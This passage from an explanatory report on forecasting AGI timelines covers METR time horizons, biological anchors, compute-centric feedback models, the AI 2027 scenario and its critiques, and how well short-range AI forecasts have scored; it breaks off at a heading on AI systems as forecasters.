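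*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, argues that one source of recent growth, the scaling up of reinforcement learning, will run out sooner. When reinforcement learning takes up 5% of a training budget, a company can do ten times as much of it and raise the total cost by only 45%. Once it takes up half the budget, the same increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. The post therefore predicted that the time horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026 this hadn't happened. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

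A slowdown would affect distant dates much more than near ones. The assumed 80% horizon is eight hours in September 2026 and doubles every four months. If it doubled only once a year from January 2028, the date for month-long tasks would move from March to June 2028, while the date for tasks that take a person a full working year would move from May 2029 to January 2032. A country deciding whether to build power stations for data centres in the 2030s should pay more attention to these limits than to METR's latest doubling time.

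### Which length counts as AGI?

The trend is good evidence for forecasts of the next year or so. The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. A cyber-defence agency in Tallinn can reasonably assume that by the end of 2027 the best models will handle checkable software tasks three to eight times as long as they do now, based on a doubling time of four to seven months. The data can't show where the growth will stop. There has been no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings, so METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off.

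Forecasting an AGI date also requires choosing a task length that counts as AGI, which METR's measurements don't specify. A month is a popular choice, but a forecaster could equally pick a year or a forty-year career of 80,000 hours. Choosing the career instead of the month adds 8.9 doublings, which take three years at the fast rate and over five at the slow one. Nobody could time a person on a career-length task, and people usually do very large projects in teams.

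Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the difficulty affects every measure of AI. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no test of AI has units that are equal across its scale. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks might be a small improvement in ability and going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks a huge one, or the other way round. Progress can therefore look steady or explosive depending on the choice of scale.

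According to METR, even an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do every job that fits into a working day, because the test tasks come mostly from software, suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, and don't involve other people. The same limits apply to a 167-hour horizon. A forecaster who uses time horizons to predict AGI therefore has to assume how performance on these tasks relates to work such as teaching a class or negotiating a contract. That assumption can affect the predicted date more than several years of new measurements would.

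## Models of AI progress and of AI speeding up AI research

Extending past test results in a straight line assumes that AI will keep improving at the same rate. Progress could speed up because AI companies now use AI to develop better AI, so each improvement may bring the next one sooner. It could also slow down if research runs short of computing power or the remaining problems are harder. Several forecasters have built mathematical models that combine these effects to produce forecast dates.

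### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so Cotra first estimated this using several comparisons with biology, called biological anchors. Most start from an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. The most demanding one counts all the computation in the evolution that led to humans, roughly 10^41 calculations. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low.

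The rest of the model estimates when a developer could afford that much computation. Spending rises, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Cotra treated better algorithms as if they were extra computing power:

effective compute = computing power used in training × efficiency of the software

The forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. Suppose the requirement is 10,000 times the effective compute developers can use today. If effective compute triples every year, they will reach the requirement in a little over eight years. If it grows tenfold every year, they will reach it in four. Making the requirement 1,000 times larger adds about six years in the first case and three in the second. The anchors differ by much more than a factor of 1,000, so the date probably depends most on how much weight each anchor gets.

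According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median of about 2050. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux". Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* called the method the best available but noted that it lacked the decades of expert work behind climate modelling.

The main idea of Cotra's 2020 forecast has proved more accurate than its date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that AI has improved since 2020 largely because of giant data centres, as Cotra expected. By early 2026, though, Cotra expected AI to reach parity with people in AI research by 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says brain comparisons in general have a surprisingly good record, since Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used them around 2000 to predict AGI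 in the late 2020s. That praise is a little early, because neither of those dates has arrived, and the one that has passed, Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, was wrong.

### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, AI never helps build its successors. Tom Davidson added that possibility in 2023. His model keeps a compute requirement for AGI but splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, which adds to the total research effort. The added research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute again.

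Economists have a standard way to describe the software part of this loop. Much simplified, it is

growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ ÷ *S*^β

Here *S* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, *R* grows slowly. Once AI does all of it, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in step with *S* and the growth rate becomes *S*^(λ−β). Progress then keeps speeding up without more chips if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger.

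With Davidson's own settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. Those settings were too conservative about both compute and algorithms. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so correcting the inputs alone moved the date by about a decade. Epoch AI's GATE, a similar model, gives 2034. Both models' results depend heavily on how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of research tasks to automating all of them, which nobody can measure before it happens.

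### What "2027" meant

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year (their mode), but their median estimates were later.

When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, its most likely year (the mode) can come well before its median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, though it is 82% likely to be wrong, and the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's pace had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

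A separate model, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, supported the story. It estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates the growth in METR's time horizons. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and stops at the horizon that each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose ten years. The forecasters gave a little under half of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model also adds a speed-up from AI's help with research, whichever curve it uses.

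The shape of the curve matters enormously. If every doubling takes 10% less time, then the time needed for all of them, however many there are, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out the speed-up from AI research.

| Length of task required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
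|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the required task length by a factor of 80, which changes the date by 28 months on the first curve and eight months on the second. The date depends far more on the 10% figure. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%.

### titotal's critique

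The sharpest criticism came in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a computational physicist who had read the code. Titotal pointed out that, on the faster curve, the model would forecast a superhuman coder before 2030 even if today's AI could manage only tasks that take a nanosecond. The original simulations varied many inputs at random but kept the crucial 10% figure fixed, with little explanation.

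titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI tools was 3% to 30%. The second method, which the forecasters preferred, seemed to rest on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. But the simulations never used the fitted curve. They used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves, which Lifland described as "informed" by the fit.

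In perhaps the most damaging demonstration, which did not depend on any mistake, titotal fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a few months. The data available in 2025 were not enough to show which curve was right, so forecasters had to choose using their own judgement.

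AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) accepts several of these points. Lifland's team paid titotal $500 and fixed an error in how the code calculated AI's help with research. That fix alone moved the median nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

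The team kept the accelerating curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. If such an AI is possible, this is a reasonable argument that the doublings must eventually speed up. But it doesn't show that they had already begun to speed up when the horizon was 15 minutes, and that assumption made the forecast date so early.

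The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone should use such models. titotal preferred plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and refused to offer a rival date. Lifland replied that people can't avoid assuming a date, because someone deciding whether to go to law school either considers the chance that AGI arrives first or acts as if it were zero. Both can be right, since a model with a 27-month error in its median can justify taking 2027 seriously without justifying a contract that pays off only if AGI arrives that year. Two volunteers did the testing in this case. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders test influential models of AI progress as rigorously as they test climate and macroeconomic models.

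### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group published a replacement, which follows a leading company through three stages. In the first, AI takes over all coding, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. In the second, AI also matches the best human researcher's *research taste*, or judgement about what to investigate, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers, possibly until it reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work.

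The inputs include forecasts of computing power and staff, METR's time horizons, and estimates of how quickly research taste improves. Some come from data and others are guesses. With Lifland's middle settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the accelerating version of the old one. AI Futures Project breaks the five-year difference down roughly as follows:

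- About two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model ignored diminishing returns and contained the bug.
- Slower growth in computing power and staff adds about a year.
- Another year comes from including the computing power that experiments need.
- The last year comes from other new estimates, mostly about time horizons.

Hardly any of this was news about AI. The group had mainly changed its mind about how research works.

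The new model still depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this one number could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable inputs, and METR's alternative has eight. The simpler model's date, about 2032, is for a different milestone, 99% automation of AI research and development, so its closeness to the other group's dates is only mildly reassuring.

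After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. Kokotajlo thought there was a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

### Later, then earlier again

The group's medians for AGI have moved in both directions. For the 2026 rows, AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
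|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Summer 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Newspapers reported the January figures as a long delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that The Guardian and others compared the old mode with a new median, and attributed to Kokotajlo results that were based on Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by two to three years.

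In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder also moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project explains that new AI models had kept up the faster recent growth in METR's time horizons, and that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The model's inputs therefore include a forecaster's impressions as well as measurements. Small changes to these inputs also affect the forecast. AI Futures Project calculated that raising Kokotajlo's current doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 would delay his date by four months.

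The date in the title of the group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a policy goal, not a later forecast. *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its story, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. On the accompanying website, also called *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

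### Replacing the time horizon

By the summer, the group had concluded that nobody could say which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to set the date, the revenue of the leading AI company and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

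months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The current uplift is the hardest of the three to estimate, and other estimates of it change the answer a great deal.

| Current coding uplift | Source of the estimate | Automated Coder, counting from August 2026 |
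|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's judgement | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its study understated the benefit of AI, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may have overstated the benefit in their own work. It is also uncertain how fast the benefit is growing. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among thirty heavy users and the second is an average from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from the difference in measurement.

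All three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged Kokotajlo. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have favoured inputs that fit their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before settling his inputs for it. The group also checks its forecasts by comparing real events with the story in *AI 2027*, and judged that summer that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's speed.

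### When coding is no longer the slow part

The models disagree most about what happens after AI can write all the code. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half planning experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding twenty times faster, the same work takes just over half as long, so research speeds up 1.9 times. Even instant coding could only double the speed, because the researcher would still have to decide which experiments to try and wait for chips to run them.

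People who expect a rapid feedback loop reply that a company with unlimited coding labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips. They also argue that AI could get better at choosing experiments, so that research would need less computing power. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste. But researchers could verify the answers to those tasks, while much of research taste involves questions whose value nobody can check for months.

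The AI Futures Model represents this dispute as one number, which is how long each doubling of AI's boost to research speed takes compared with the one before. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long. In the AI Futures Model's middle case, improvements in taste alone make each take 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months at the old ratio and 45 months at the new one. The 1.2 figure leaves out extra chips and better coding, which would shorten the doublings, and in 38% of the simulations each doubling is still shorter than the last.

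The model had left out the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from a better algorithm. The summer update added this delay, which made very fast outcomes less likely. But Lifland thinks the model is too slow overall because it leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. In December 2025 he put the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

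### Three companies measure the loop

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, twice the share in March.

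Neither figure measures how much research has sped up. If people at Anthropic did as much as before and Claude's 26% share came on top of that, the total would be 1.35 times what people did alone. Research would speed up by that much only if Claude's projects were as valuable as everyone else's and the company had enough chips for all of them. If Claude instead took over work that people would have done anyway, and they spent the time saved checking it, the gain could be close to nothing. Still, if the tools were useless, it would be hard to explain why Claude's share rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months and the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled in seven.

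Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

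Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight on the question of speed because it compares the claim with a measured trend. But the two statements may be compatible. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep progress steady. AI could be supplying that extra effort, in which case the index would rise in a straight line but would flatten without AI's help.

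Governments in Canberra or Brussels can't make these measurements themselves. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's speed-up of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains in capability. They also conclude that the companies are best placed to track it, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be much less reliable. The three companies currently report a share of work, a success rate and a trend in capability, which can't be compared directly. A common set of figures would need to include at least the computing power spent on experiments, the hours people spend supervising, and how much capability the company gains from a fixed amount of compute.

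### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he instead predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's advance in mathematics.

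Two weeks later Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which the researcher Ege Erdil, the sceptic, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert.

Part of the ten-year gap comes from the difference in targets, because AI could surpass every expert well before it automated every job. The rest depends on whether mathematics is a good guide to AI research. A mathematician needs almost no equipment, and a computer can check a finished proof within hours. An AI researcher may need thousands of chips for weeks to find out whether a promising idea works, and the result can change on a larger model. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that AI can reason through problems that defeated experts, but little evidence about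 whether a shortage of chips will hold back AI research.

A better test would be a period in which a leading company's computing power grew slowly and AI did most of its research. Patel's dates would look more likely if capability still rose faster than before, and Erdil's would look more likely if progress slowed along with the supply of chips.

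## Short-range AI forecasts that can already be scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but many forecasts of smaller events, such as AI systems' test scores a year later, can now be compared with what happened. These comparisons are the only direct evidence of how accurate AI forecasters are.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

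| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not really separate failures. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1-in-32,000 chance of this combination of results. If one cause drove all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and the errors were probably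 much closer to one large misjudgement than to four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the specialists' better forecasts on AI were offset by worse ones on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The AI results are therefore only weak evidence that AI specialists have better judgement about AI, since specialists may just tend to be optimistic about their own subject.

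Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts and showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. A ministry in Santiago that can't afford a forecasting panel would have lost little accuracy on these questions by extending the current trend instead.

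Forecasters have also underestimated AI outside this tournament. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI scores on MATH and other tests between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low, and the actual scores fell in the far upper tail of what they had thought possible.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

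Forecasters who follow AI closely did much better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited its readers and followers to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Of the 421 people who took part, most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
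|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
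| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so pooling the two groups cancelled most of the error. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

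The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI attributes that miss mainly to respondents underestimating how much a model could help someone with basic training. Security agencies outside the United States and China should note that two of the survey's clearest underestimates were about abilities an attacker could use against them from anywhere.

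Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the question's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. The same people overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology, so they erred in both directions on questions about the world outside the tests.

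About a third of respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, with an average of 81%. For revenue, only 58% did. The test results are impressive, but they cover only five outcomes in one year, and most of the ranges could have missed together if o3's successors had disappointed.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. The later group scored slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some forecasters who take early AGI seriously also scored well. Ajeya Cotra came third, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AGI dates are among the earliest of any prominent forecaster, came 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project.

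### Overtaken within weeks

LEAP's panellists are more senior than AI Digest's readers, but their test forecasts have been less accurate. They expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, to be 14% in 2026. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that this set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The improvement was real but smaller than it looks in percentages.

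The panel's error is clearer in its forecasts of METR's time horizon. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the wave had closed.

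The panellists' forecasts imply growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 or 3.5 in just over eight months, a doubling time of about seven months. That matches METR's original long-run rate, but in January METR had reported a much faster recent rate. A doubling time of four months would have given a December forecast of over six hours. The panellists may not have extrapolated from the older rate, but their forecasts are consistent with that out-of-date trend.

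The median expert also saw an even chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster saw an even chance by 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a fifth of a working week, AI reached eight hours in September 2026.

### A million-dollar problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, LEAP's panellists forecast when AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar forecasts. In a later interview, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster said the question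 hadn't felt harder than others, but that only the accuracy of the forecasts shows how hard a question was.

AI did it within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof, found by an internal system, that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

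This surprise lets us check the panellists' reasons, although one surprise doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. People with low forecasts argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that the current kind of AI couldn't produce, or pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. People with high forecasts argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers. The second argument has held up much better. Anyone who now puts AGI decades away because they think today's methods can't produce original work needs a new argument, or at least a narrower one.

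Inside knowledge did not help much. OpenAI set its unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, a week before it published the proof. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems with AI tools for nearly a year, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's model had learned from their drafts. Whether it did affects who deserves credit but not how the forecast is scored, because the forecasting question also counts substantial help from AI.

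The official result could still be hard to interpret, because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Some panellists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because of this delay, so the 10% was partly a forecast of when the institute would make an award.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* tells a story rather than giving probabilities, so its creators grade it by how fast real events are moving compared with the story. If a change that takes six months in the story takes a year in reality, the pace is 50%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%.

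The story predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the model's corrected curve, or 66% when compared with the erroneous curve the group originally published. The estimated effect of AI on the speed of AI research was well behind the forecast, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025 since writing the story.

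The average also depends on how the group combines the results. The group got an average pace of 65% by averaging over categories. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

In its latest grading, from summer 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario. Some of the improvement over the earlier grading may come from a change of method, because the group left out older predictions this time, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 test scores. The scenario's biggest error was about public concern, which hardly rose in one survey. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group found no sign of that. Its prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind was nearly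 right, since one comparison puts the gap at seven months.

The story reaches full automation of coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 90% of the story's speed, that would take 23 months, until March 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until March 2028. But every event graded so far comes from the early part of the story, in which AI improves steadily and companies spend more on it. The later part, in which AI takes over research and progress becomes several times faster, is set at dates that haven't arrived yet. Someone who expected AI to keep improving for years without that acceleration could have written much the same account of 2025.

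Some of the story's figures for the end of 2026 will be easy to check in January, including annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company. In a central version of the group's old model, run at the story's speed, the 80% time horizon also reaches about three working weeks by then. Astra's time horizon in September was well short of that, at one week, and was probably measured at the easier 50% standard.

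The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a longer public record. It has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Unlike lists of famous failures, this record includes the successes. But the predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. It would be excellent if the predictions were long shots and poor if they were near-certainties.

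### From next year's scores to an AGI date

Forecasts of AI test scores mostly predicted too little progress. General panels were far off, while people immersed in AI were close on average and sometimes expected too much, as with SWE-bench Verified. A reader might correct for this by moving every panel's AGI date earlier. For example, if LEAP's experts were five years too late on a programming test, their AGI date of 2050 might become 2045 or 2040.

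That correction assumes forecasters haven't learned anything, and some have. LEAP's superforecasters rated AI's importance by 2040 higher in 2026 than they had nine months earlier. Organisers also tend to pick tests on which AI still scores low, which leaves far more room for scores to beat forecasts than to fall short of them. The tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP's programming question all cover the same few years of unusually fast progress in language models, so their misses don't amount to many independent trials.

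A larger difficulty, as with time horizons, is that no test shows what score AI would need before it could do most jobs. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil is how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards AGI, rather than how fast they expect the scores to rise. Suppose two forecasters both correctly predict that AI will score 80% on a test of office tasks next year. One thinks that offices can then run without people by 2031, while the other thinks that the remaining 20%, along with everything the test leaves out, will take until 2050. The result gives no reason to prefer either date. This may be why AI Digest's respondents with short and long timelines did about equally well.

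The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants gave long-term estimates similar to everyone else's. The analysis covers catastrophes by 2100, not AGI dates, but an official who wanted to adopt the timeline of the best short-range forecasters would probably find that it also differs little from other forecasters' timelines.

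More results are due in 2030, but they may be less informative than people expect. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

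Checking short-range forecasts is still useful because it can show that a forecaster has misjudged the current state of AI. A forecaster who expected an eight-hour time horizon in 2030 and AGI in 2050 had some view of how the first would lead to the second. If AI has passed the first milestone more than three years early, they should either bring the second date forward or explain why the remaining steps have become harder. Repeating 2050 without comment would suggest that the date never depended on evidence about AI. Some decisions also need forecasts only one year ahead. A cyber-defence agency in Singapore setting next year's budget can use forecasts of hacking tests directly, as long as it takes into account that the last ones were 20 points too low.

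Almost nothing in this record is about other countries. The revenue is that of American companies, the opinion poll covers Americans, and the tests take place in laboratories. Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away that keep a running record of who forecasts correctly. Indonesia could run one on its own questions, such as whether the newest American model will be on sale there within a month of its release. Within two years, it would have evidence that no foreign panel can provide.

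### AI systems as forecasters

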